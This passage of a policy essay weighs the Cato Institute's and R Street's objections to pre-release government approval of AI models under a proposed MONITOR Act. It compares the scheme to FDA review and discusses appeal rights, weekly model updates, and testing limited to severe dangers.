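Cato calls the current process "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than open licensing. It opposes FDA-style approval but acknowledges that the FDA has established procedures, must tie its decisions to specific risks and answers to Congress. It wants Congress to write clear rules that cover only significant risks and let others challenge officials' decisions. Supporters of the MONITOR Act could accept most of that, but they disagree with Cato about whether officials should be able to hold back a model until it passes.

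A law would make abuse easier to challenge but wouldn't rule it out. The FDA works under detailed laws and still gave fast-review vouchers to two companies as part of price deals with the president. A developer with a legal right to written reasons and an appeal would be in a better position than Anthropic was in June, though a small developer might still run out of money before it won.

R Street's argument about speed is harder to answer. Developers update models weekly or even daily, so an audit can be out of date by the time it ends, and each required approval gives opponents a chance to stop progress. Developers might also move abroad. Approving a range of updates in advance would avoid many repeat reviews, and testing only for severe dangers would keep the remaining ones short. But testing a major new model thoroughly would still delay it, so a regulator would have to show that the danger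 it was testing for was serious enough to justify withholding a useful product.
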